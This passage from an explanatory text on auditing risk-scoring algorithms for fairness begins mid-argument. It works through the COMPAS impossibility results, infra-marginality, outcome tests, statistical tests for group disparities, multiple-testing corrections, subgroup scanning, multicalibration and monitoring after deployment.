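Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5. The tool flags 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Because its PPV is 0.6, it also flags about 233 of the 500 who will not, a false alarm rate of 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 210 of the 300 people who will reoffend and 140 of the 700 who will not, a false alarm rate of 20%.

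A designer could instead equalise the two error rates and let the predictive values differ. Chouldechova tried this on the Broward data, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Black defendants rated higher-risk would then have been more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same rating, and a judge who knew this would have had a reason to treat the rating differently by race.

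A yes-or-no flag cannot have the same PPV, miss rate and false alarm rate in two groups with different base rates, except in two cases. The first is a tool that never raises a false alarm. Its PPV is 1, so the right-hand side of the identity is zero whatever the base rate. Perfect prediction is an example, in which the tool also has no misses. The second, which has no practical use, is a tool whose flags are always wrong.

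Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
- The same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome. Call it *x*.
- The same average score in both groups among people who do not. Call it *y*.

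Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Rearranging gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*). Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the division is impossible.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. When the base rates are equal, a score that gives everybody the base rate meets all three, but a judge could not use it to distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

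Selection rates face a similar limit, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show. Suppose a bank preselects mortgage applicants, and let *h* be the share of good payers whom it selects and *f* the share of bad payers. A group in which a fraction *p* would repay has a selection rate of *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *h* and *f* are the same in both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

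(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*h* − *f*).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *h* equals *f*, which means the bank picks good and bad payers equally often, as a lottery would. In one of their examples, 33% of experienced workers repay on time but only 10% of young workers do. The bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of the good payers in each. It then has to select 10% of the bad payers among the experienced workers and 26% among the young.

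Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, raise this because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has issued a framework in which it tells organisations to compare selection rates when they use profiling to choose people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking the base rates first. That is sensible but often difficult, because organisations tend to compare selection rates when they do not know the outcomes. They would need something like the French benefits agency's random inspections to estimate the base rates.

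### One cut-off, different error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even if a court knows every defendant's exact risk and applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the court detains anyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending, and each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Risk of 20% | Risk of 60% | Risk of 90% | False alarm rate | Miss rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 30% | 23% | 66% |
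| Group B | 800 | 100 | 100 | 7% | 52% | 75% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, but the false alarm rate in group A is about four times the rate in group B. The rate is higher in A because A has far more people with a 60% risk, and four in ten of them would not have reoffended.

Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Whether the court applied the same standard to both groups depends on how it treated people close to the cut-off. An error rate also averages over people far from the cut-off, so it varies with the spread of risk in each group. Error rates can therefore differ even when base rates are equal. If everyone in a third group had a risk of exactly 43%, the base rate in A, the court would detain none of them, and the group would have a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

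Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own model of violent reoffending in Broward County and used a single cut-off that detained 30% of defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. A gap like the one ProPublica found can therefore arise without a stricter cut-off for black defendants. The gap can still be harmful, since the people wrongly detained lose their liberty whatever its cause.

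### Judging decisions by their results

The *outcome test* is meant to detect unequal standards from the results of decisions. If a bank's minority borrowers default less often than its other borrowers, the bank may have demanded more of them before lending. For detention, the test compares how often detained people in each group would have reoffended if released. A lower rate in one group suggests that the court detained people in that group on weaker grounds.

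The test gives the wrong answer when applied to the table. Of the people detained, 66% in A and 75% in B would have reoffended, so the court appears to have been stricter with A, although it used the same cut-off for both groups. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the court detained everyone in a third group, made up of 100 people with a 20% risk of reoffending and 200 with a 90% risk. Two-thirds of them would have reoffended, almost the same share as among those detained in A, although the court applied a far harsher standard to this group.

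The legal scholar Ian Ayres raised this objection to outcome tests. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) explains that his remedy is to compare outcomes at the cut-off instead of averaging over everyone. In the table, the least risky people the court detained had a 60% risk in both groups, so the corrected test finds no difference. In Broward County, it would find a difference between women and men. If a judge detained everyone with a COMPAS score of 7 or more, women who scored 7 would reoffend less than half the time and men who scored 7 more than 60% of the time, so the standard would in effect be stricter for women.

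An auditor can make this comparison for an algorithm because its scores and cut-off are on record, whereas a human judge's cut-off is usually unknown. Even with an algorithm, chance can have a large effect on the result if few people score near the cut-off.

### Which comparison should count

According to Ferrara, an auditor usually picks one metric and compares it with a fixed limit, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates. The choice of metric can depend on the harm, so an auditor might use the false alarm rate if a flag leads to jail and the miss rate if it leads to extra care. In 2016, the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed that error rates be equal across groups. Srebro told ProPublica that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

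Chouldechova's paper shows how to calculate the effect of unequal false alarm rates on penalties. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average penalties of black and white defendants who do not reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the gap in false alarm rates. With ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points and an extra ten months in jail, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants.

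Equalising the rates also has a drawback. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated its size for rules that detain 30% of Broward defendants, compared with a single cut-off.

| Rates made equal | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| False alarm rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

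The increases occur because the best way to equalise the rates is to use a different cut-off for each group. In a related example, Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a cut-off of 25% for everyone. Equal false alarm rates would require cut-offs of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, as is clear from the argument that follows.) Some white defendants would go to jail at a level of risk at which black defendants would be released, and communities where released black defendants lived would bear more of the crime.

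A designer could also equalise false alarm rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually discarded information that distinguished low-risk from high-risk black defendants. By the time the false alarm rates matched, the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. An auditor who looked only at the false alarm rates would have recorded this as an improvement.

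Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and set one cut-off based on the costs and benefits of the decision. If detaining someone costs *c* and preventing a crime is worth *b*, detaining a person with risk *r* is worthwhile when *rb* ≥ *c*, or *r* ≥ *c* ÷ *b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cut-off is 50%. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues that fairness is a matter of appropriate cut-offs, and that calibration is necessary because a miscalibrated score in effect applies the wrong cut-off to some people. Neither paper considers calibration sufficient, and even the redlining bank's scores could be calibrated.

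This approach fixes the fault in the outcome test, but it depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that the scores are close to people's true risks. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a system's decisions differ from those that a single cut-off on the true risks would produce, but nobody observes those risks directly. The second is that an error does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that different cut-offs may be justified if detention does more damage in some communities than in others.

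The cost-benefit rule also depends on who sets *c* and *b*. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, a court that followed the rule would stop using these scores to detain people, and the argument about their error rates would be irrelevant.

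Narayanan's own, more general objection is that COMPAS might have been unjust even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed may be wrong whatever their race, and defendants may have no real means of challenging a score. He argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, including the institution and its staff, so it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair. He thinks group metrics are at best diagnostics that can warn of discrimination, and that no one should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

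Hiring software is Narayanan's most persuasive example. Vendors commission bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed an independent audit of whether their products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the candidate's score considerably. Narayanan has called such products "elaborate random number generators". The formula from Bargh and colleagues shows that a tool can have identical selection rates and error rates in every group because it selects good and bad candidates equally often. It would then pass an audit of those rates despite being unable to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

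Metrics for the algorithm alone can also miss disparities that arise when people use it. After Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. According to the research that Narayanan cites, the score was no more biased than the judges had been. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this, and the researchers found it only by comparing outcomes by race. The case therefore supports comparing groups on the final decisions as well as on the scores.

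## Separating a real disparity from chance

Even if a tool treated two groups identically, their measured miss rates would rarely match, because in any one year a few more patients from one group would happen to score just below the cut-off. The comparisons so far have ignored this variation. An auditor who finds a gap has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

In the running example, the tool missed 200 of the 2,000 people in need in group A (10%) and 100 of the 500 in group B (20%). The 10-point gap is exact for those 2,500 people, but chance matters when the health system uses it to draw conclusions about the patients it will screen next year.

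### The z-test and its limits

The usual method, the *two-sample z-test*, begins by assuming that both groups have the same true miss rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is the overall one, *m* = 300 ÷ 2,500 = 12%. If the assumption were right, the measured gap would vary around zero from one batch of patients to the next. Its typical variation, the *standard error*, would be

√[*m*(1 − *m*) × (1/2,000 + 1/500)] ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

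Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a *z* of about 6.2. Auditors conventionally call a gap *statistically significant* if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When there is no true difference, chance produces a *z* that extreme in 5% of audits, and one as extreme as 6.2 in fewer than one in a billion.

Now suppose the auditor has a twentieth of the data, with 10 of 100 people missed in A and 5 of 25 in B. The rates are the same, but the standard error is 7.3 points and *z* is only about 1.4. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 17% of audits, so the result is not significant. (This does not mean that there is a 17% chance that the tool treats the groups equally. The 17% is calculated on the assumption that it does.)

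A *confidence interval* is more informative than *z* because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data. The auditor calculates a 95% interval by taking the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error now based on each group's own miss rate. The interval is 6.3 to 13.7 points for the full audit and −6.7 to 26.7 for the small one. The small audit is therefore compatible with slightly better treatment for group B than for A, and also with a gap more than twice the measured one.

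*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. If the true miss rates are 10% and 20%, the small audit has a power of about 31%, so it would fail to detect the disparity about seven times in ten. Raising the power to 80% would take about 115 people in need from B and 460 from A. A small audit that "found no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that no disparity exists.

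Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, an auditor can claim a disparity for a group whose members were all refused only if the group has at least 35 members. A rough check gives the same figure, since the chance of 35 refusals in a row at that rate is 0.9<sup>35</sup>, or about 2.5%, which is the limit for one side of a two-sided 5% test.

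Their method uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. They compared it with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points. In 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, the 10-point rule flagged one small group about half the time, while their test never did. A test with little power would also consistently find nothing, so this consistency is only limited evidence that their test works well.

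Large samples, by contrast, can make even small gaps statistically significant. With 100,000 people in need in each group, miss rates of 10% and 10.5% give a *z* of about 3.7. The gap is almost certainly real, but the health system may reasonably consider it too small to matter. Ferrara and colleagues count any statistically significant departure from parity as a violation. This avoids having to choose a tolerance, but the result then depends heavily on how much data the auditor has.

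### Requiring evidence of equality

*Equivalence testing* deals with both problems. It came from drug regulation, where companies have to show that two products work alike, and Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, adapt it to algorithms. For the running example, the steps would be:

1. Before looking at the data, fix a tolerance. Suppose the largest acceptable gap is 5 points in either direction.
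2. Take as the starting hypothesis that the true gap is unacceptable, meaning 5 points or more.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the gap.
4. Pass the tool only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Fail it if the whole interval lies outside that range. In any other case, the verdict is "insufficient information".

The procedure uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests at 5% each. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the upper end of the interval falls below 5 points in 5% of audits, so the chance of wrongly passing the tool is at most 5%.

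The table shows the results of both tests for the original tool and for an improved version that misses 12% of the people in need in group B.

| Tool and number in need (A, B) | Measured gap | *z* | Significance test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2,000, 500) | 10 points | 6.2 | Significant | 6.9 to 13.1 | Fail |
| Original (100, 25) | 10 points | 1.4 | Not significant | −4.1 to 24.1 | Insufficient information |
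| Improved (2,000, 500) | 2 points | 1.3 | Not significant | −0.6 to 4.6 | Pass |
| Improved (100, 25) | 2 points | 0.3 | Not significant | −9.8 to 13.8 | Insufficient information |

The significance test gives the same result in the last three rows, although only the third contains good evidence that the gap is small. If a rule cleared every tool without a significant disparity, the operator of the original tool would benefit from a small audit. The equivalence test requires the operator to collect enough data to show that the gap is within the tolerance.

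Passing can require a lot of data. With 25 people in need in B and 100 in A each year, a clinic would need about five years of records before even a measured gap of zero could pass. Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning the sample size, but it accounts for only the nearer edge of the tolerance. If both groups had a true miss rate of 10%, the formula would give about 280 people in need in B, and four times as many in A, for an 80% chance of passing. The actual chance would be about 60%, because the measured gap could fall outside the tolerance on either side. The auditor would need about 390 in B for an 80% chance.

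Huang and Hooker tested their procedure on car-insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois insurers. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, at addresses in 923 zip codes. After adjusting for the state's figures on insurance losses and for whether the address was in Chicago, they found that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white. All 34 insurers failed the test. The data cover neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and some of the differences may have legitimate reasons that the two adjustments did not capture.

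The result also depended on the tolerance. To pass, an insurer had to keep the ratio between premiums within the four-fifths range (0.8 to 1.25) and the difference below 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, had a 90% interval for the ratio of about 1.08 to 1.11, so it would have passed on the ratio alone. It failed because its gap was $34.

A pricing algorithm always gives the same price for the same customer details, so the scatter around an auditor's regression line arises because the line only approximates the algorithm, not because of chance. The ordinary formula for the standard error assumes random scatter of constant size. When Huang and Hooker used a formula without that assumption, the standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times as large, depending on the insurer. An auditor who used the ordinary formula could therefore miss disparities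 or find false ones.

### Who has to prove what

Some audits start from the hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance and declare a violation only if the data contradict it. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) take this approach in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculating a lower bound on the gap without assuming any particular distribution. In the running example, the auditor could certify a violation in the full audit, where the lower end of the 90% interval is 6.9 points, above the tolerance of 5, but not in the small audit, where it is −4.1. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to tolerances that allow a larger gap in one direction than in the other.

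Tang and colleagues recommend this test for formal findings, where a false accusation does serious harm. For early warning, they offer more sensitive versions, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms when the true gap equals the tolerance.

An equivalence test and a test for violations usually agree when there is plenty of data. They differ when the interval straddles the tolerance, because the tool then fails the equivalence test but the other test finds no violation. Huang and Hooker argue that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. American discrimination law puts much of that burden on the person bringing the claim. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that a worker who brings a disparate-impact claim must first show a disparity. If the employer then shows a business need for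 the practice, the worker must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, often without access to the model or its training data.

The starting hypothesis also affects the incentive to collect more data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare an "optimist", who assumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who assumes the reverse. The optimist credits the model with the upper end of each group's confidence interval, and the pessimist with the lower end. In the running example, the tool finds 80% of the people in need in group B. If that rate came from 25 people, the optimist would credit the tool with finding 93% and the pessimist with 67%. With the same rate among 500 people, the figures would be 83% and 77%. More data would lower the optimist's estimate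 and raise the pessimist's, so an operator facing an optimistic auditor has a reason not to collect more.

Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 datasets and found that even the optimist's figure tended to rise with more data. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which made the models more accurate, so the finding offers little reassurance about an operator whose model is already finished.

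For a tool that decides who receives medical care, the pessimist's rule seems better, since usually only the operator can collect the missing outcomes. But if a clinic can never gather enough records on a small group to pass, the rule may lead it to give up a useful tool or merge the group with a larger one.

### Why measured gaps are too large

With more than two groups, auditors often report a single summary, such as the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Suppose ten groups each contain 100 people in need, and the true miss rate in every group is 10%. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 points. The highest and lowest rates lie about 3.1 standard errors apart on average, so chance alone produces an expected gap of about 9 points. With only two groups, the expected gap would be about 3.4 points.

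Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward statistical bias in all six summaries they examined, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. Several of these summaries are built into widely used auditing software. The bias can also distort comparisons between groupings. If an auditor divides the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the gaps by language will tend to look larger even if the tool performs equally well for everyone. A fixed limit on the largest gap would therefore penalise an operator for examining finer groups.

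For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the size of the bias. Each measured rate is the true rate plus an independent error, so

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error.

In the ten-group example, the right-hand side is 0 + 3² = 9 squared points. The correction is to estimate the average squared standard error from the data and subtract it. A negative result is set to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

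Putting an interval around the corrected figure requires a second correction. A common method is the *bootstrap*, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. Every new sample contains random error from both the original data and the redrawing, so the squared standard error to subtract is almost twice as large.

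Lum and colleagues checked this by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups of equal size. When the groups had the same true rate, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance with no correction or with only one, but 99.7% did with both corrections. When the true rates differed, 15.4% of the intervals contained the true variance with no correction, 67.6% with one and 94.9% with both.

They then examined a model that predicts which Americans in a 1994 census dataset earn more than $50,000. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model identified appeared to differ by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero. This does not show that the rates are equal, for the same reason that the small audit of the hospital tool did not.

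An auditor cannot correct the largest gap with an equally simple subtraction, but can simulate how large it would be by chance alone. In the ten-group example, the largest gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant at the 5% level.

### Estimating rates for small groups

Some disparities appear only for particular combinations of characteristics, but dividing the data by combination quickly produces tiny groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from a fairly modest list of attributes that includes nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race,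 age and sex had fewer than 25 members. Auditors often drop such groups or combine them under "other".

*Pooled estimates* keep them in the analysis by borrowing information from everyone else. The simplest version moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, by more if the group is small:

adjusted rate = *w* × group's rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + λ).

Here *n* is the size of the group and λ controls the amount of borrowing. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations are across small groups. If λ is 25, group B's measured miss rate of 20% falls to 16% when the group has 25 people in need, but only to 19.6% when it has 500. The hospital planner's midpoint estimate for the small clinic was this kind of pooled estimate. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes a related method that borrows from chosen reference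 groups.

The bias from moving estimates towards the average harmed nobody in the planner's case, but it can do harm in an audit. If a small group's miss rate really is 20%, the adjustment hides part of the disparity that the audit was meant to find.

Herlihy and colleagues try to limit this by borrowing more selectively. Their regression estimates the rate for Hispanic women over 80 from data on Hispanic patients, women and people over 80, and from medical facts such as earlier hospital stays. It also has a separate term for each exact combination, with a penalty that keeps the term at zero unless the data support it. They drew their sample from about 74,000 admissions, so they could compare the estimates with the rates in the full data. Their method and two older forms of pooling were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where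 their method tended to do best. The confidence intervals from their method were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

Even so, Herlihy and colleagues could not detect a difference in miss rates between the groups. They concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether the rates differed, and said explicitly that failing to detect a difference was not evidence of equal performance. Pooling gets more information out of a small sample, but often not enough to replace collecting more data.

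### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests enough groups will find a disparity somewhere. If the auditor tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level, and the tool treats them all alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. (Testing the same tool repeatedly over time causes a similar problem.)

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each group's disparity must reach a *z* of about 3.0 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the auditor needs nearly twice as many people in each group for the same 80% power.

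The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged groups that the auditor has flagged wrongly. It needs only a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no true disparity. Suppose the auditor tests ten groups, accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, and obtains these p-values, in order:

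0.001, 0.008, 0.024, 0.039, 0.07, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9.

The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.10. The fourth p-value, 0.039, is the last that does not exceed its limit, 0.04, so the auditor flags the first four groups. Testing each group separately at 10% would have flagged five, and Bonferroni at 10% only two.

The 10% is an average over many audits, so all four flags in a particular audit could be wrong. Whether a group is flagged also depends on the other groups' results. The fourth group, with the same data, would not have been flagged if the other nine had shown no disparity. The method is therefore better suited to deciding which groups to investigate than to deciding whether one group has a valid complaint.

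Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that, with enough data, their method keeps the false discovery rate within its limit if the groups do not overlap. For yes-or-no measures such as false alarms, this holds even if the groups overlap. They applied the method to the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false alarm rate more than 5 points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among black defendants, the excess was concentrated in the young, which ProPublica's comparison by race could not show.

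### Simultaneous guarantees

Cherian and Candès require stronger protection against false assurances than against false flags, because a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a false assurance can leave people exposed to harm. They calculate a bound on the disparity in every group so that, with a chosen probability, all the bounds are correct at once. An auditor can then choose any group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

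The method needs predictions and outcomes that the developer did not use for training, and a definition of the groups to cover. There can be infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range, as long as their boundaries are not arbitrarily complicated. A computer resamples the data many times, as in the bootstrap above, and each time records the largest error in any group. These largest errors determine how wide the bounds must be.

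Small groups get wide bounds, so the method needs a lot of data to give useful assurances about them. In one simulation, with 100 records it certified only 15% of the groups that truly met the limit, and with 1,600 records it certified 74%. The guarantee is also exact only for very large samples. In the same simulation, the probability that every bound was correct was between 81% and 89%, below the promised 90%.

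### Searching for groups nobody chose

All these methods require the auditor to list the groups or at least describe them. A tool can pass on every listed group and still fail people at the intersections. Suppose there are 250 people in need in each of these groups:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 15% missed | 5% missed | 10% missed |
| White patients | 5% missed | 15% missed | 10% missed |
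| Everyone | 10% missed | 10% missed | 10% missed |

Separate audits by race and by sex can each find no disparity even when a tool misses black women three times as often as black men. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017).

*Subgroup scanning* is a systematic search for such combinations. The auditor supplies the records and a list of attributes, and a program looks for the combination with the largest disparity, usually giving more weight to larger groups. Because the program picks the worst group out of many, an ordinary z-test on that group would be misleading. One solution is to shuffle the outcomes at random among the people in need, which removes any real disparity, and repeat the search hundreds of times. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, luck alone would produce a result that large only about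 5% of the time. This is evidence that a disparity exists somewhere, but the boundaries of the group may still be partly accidental.

Another solution is to search one part of the data for disparities and test the groups found there on the rest. Cherian and Candès recommend this when there are too many groups to list. The tests are then valid, but each stage uses only part of the sample, which makes disparities in small groups harder to detect.

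Searching can also take too long. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.5 billion possible definitions. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a disadvantaged subgroup is equivalent to a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method for a restricted version of the problem. Many measures for comparing groups also need a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points to maximum subgroup discrepancy, a measure that needs far fewer records.

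Kearns and colleagues keep the statistics manageable by multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with the limit. Without such weighting, a search would always end at a group of one person, whom the tool has missed either 0% or 100% of the time. But Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weighting lowers the standard for small groups. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population can never exceed it, however badly the tool performs. With a 70-point disparity, that group would score 0.007 and pass. If better record-keeping raised its share of the data to 2%, it would score 0.014 and fail, so the operator would have an incentive to leave those people out of the records. The overall miss rate in the running example has the same weakness.

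### Multicalibration

A designer can also try to prevent hidden disparities when building the score. *Multicalibration*, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a long list of possibly overlapping groups. A score of 0.3 has to mean a 30% risk for women, for people over 80 and for women over 80. The designer needs the list of groups and a random sample of people with known outcomes. Multicalibration guarantees that the calibration error stays below a chosen level, ε, in every group on the list.

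*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data multicalibration needs. Calibrating a score for the population as a whole to within an error of ε takes a sample proportional to 1/ε². Multicalibration takes a sample roughly proportional to 1/ε³, and no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The original 2018 algorithm needed far more, with a requirement that grew as 1/ε⁷. The number of groups has little effect because the requirement grows only with its logarithm, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles that factor.

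If the list of groups is short and fixed, the designer can bring the required sample size back to the order of 1/ε² by estimating a separate rate for each combination of group memberships. But ten overlapping groups can create 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that when scores have to report several features of the outcome at once, each additional feature adds one to the exponent of 1/ε.

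The methods that reach the 1/ε³ rate produce a randomised score, so two patients with identical records may receive different scores. A hospital might find that hard to explain to a patient it turned away.

These results also weight the error they limit by the group's share of the population. If ε is 0.05, a group that makes up less than 5% of the population meets the requirement whatever scores it receives. To hold a group that makes up a tenth of the population to an average error of 5 points, the designer has to set ε at 0.005, which takes about a thousand times as much data as setting it at 0.05. A calibrated score can still have unequal miss rates across groups, as the COMPAS dispute showed, so an auditor would have to test those separately.

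## Checking a system after deployment

A clinic that tests its tool in January may still be using it in December, on patients who differ from those in the test and with software that the supplier has since changed. Even if the January test was statistically sound, its result may no longer describe how well the tool works.

### Why one test is not enough

In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model, widely used software that warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports a 43% increase in alerts. The likely cause was a change in the patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than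 a quarter of hospital patients with Covid in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

Slower changes are harder to notice. Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They measured the models' performance every quarter until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The gap in accuracy between women and men, which favoured women at the start, widened for all three outcomes. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients.

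Updating a model can also change how it treats different groups. Davis and colleagues tested a procedure that recalibrated each model whenever its predictions for the whole population drifted. The procedure brought the accuracy gap between women and men almost back to its original size in the model predicting readmission, reduced it somewhat in the model predicting death, and had no effect in the model predicting pneumonia. The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened only for men, which narrowed the calibration gap between the sexes. The updates then helped men more than women, and the gap widened again. A gap that widens because one group's predictions improve harms nobody, so an auditor should track each group's rate as well as the difference. The study was exploratory and made many comparisons without correcting for their number, though it used a stricter significance threshold than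 usual (1%).

The same updated model can perform differently from place to place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the AUC of version 2 of the Epic model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems.

A tool can also change the outcomes that an auditor later uses to judge it. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B each have a 40% chance of an emergency admission. The tool correctly scores them all at 40%, and the hospital gives them extra care. This care cuts the risk to 20% in A but only to 30% in B, whose members live farther from the clinics. The hospital then records 200 admissions in A and 300 in B. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would conclude that the tool overstated everyone's risk, especially in A. If the hospital retrained the model on these records and kept a cut-off of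 25%, everyone in A would lose the extra care and their risk would return to 40%. As with refused loan applicants, the auditor needs to know what would have happened if the hospital had made the other decision.

Harm can also move to a part of the process that nobody is checking. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a study of ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see of a passenger's request. Researchers found no discrimination at the request stage, where earlier work had documented it, but found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

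### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Repeating a bias test after deployment raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many groups at once does. Suppose a tool treats two groups equally and a clinic tests it at the 5% level every week on new patients. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. If the clinic instead reanalyses all the data collected so far each week, the chance is lower because the tests share data, but it still reaches about 32% after a year and keeps rising as testing continues.

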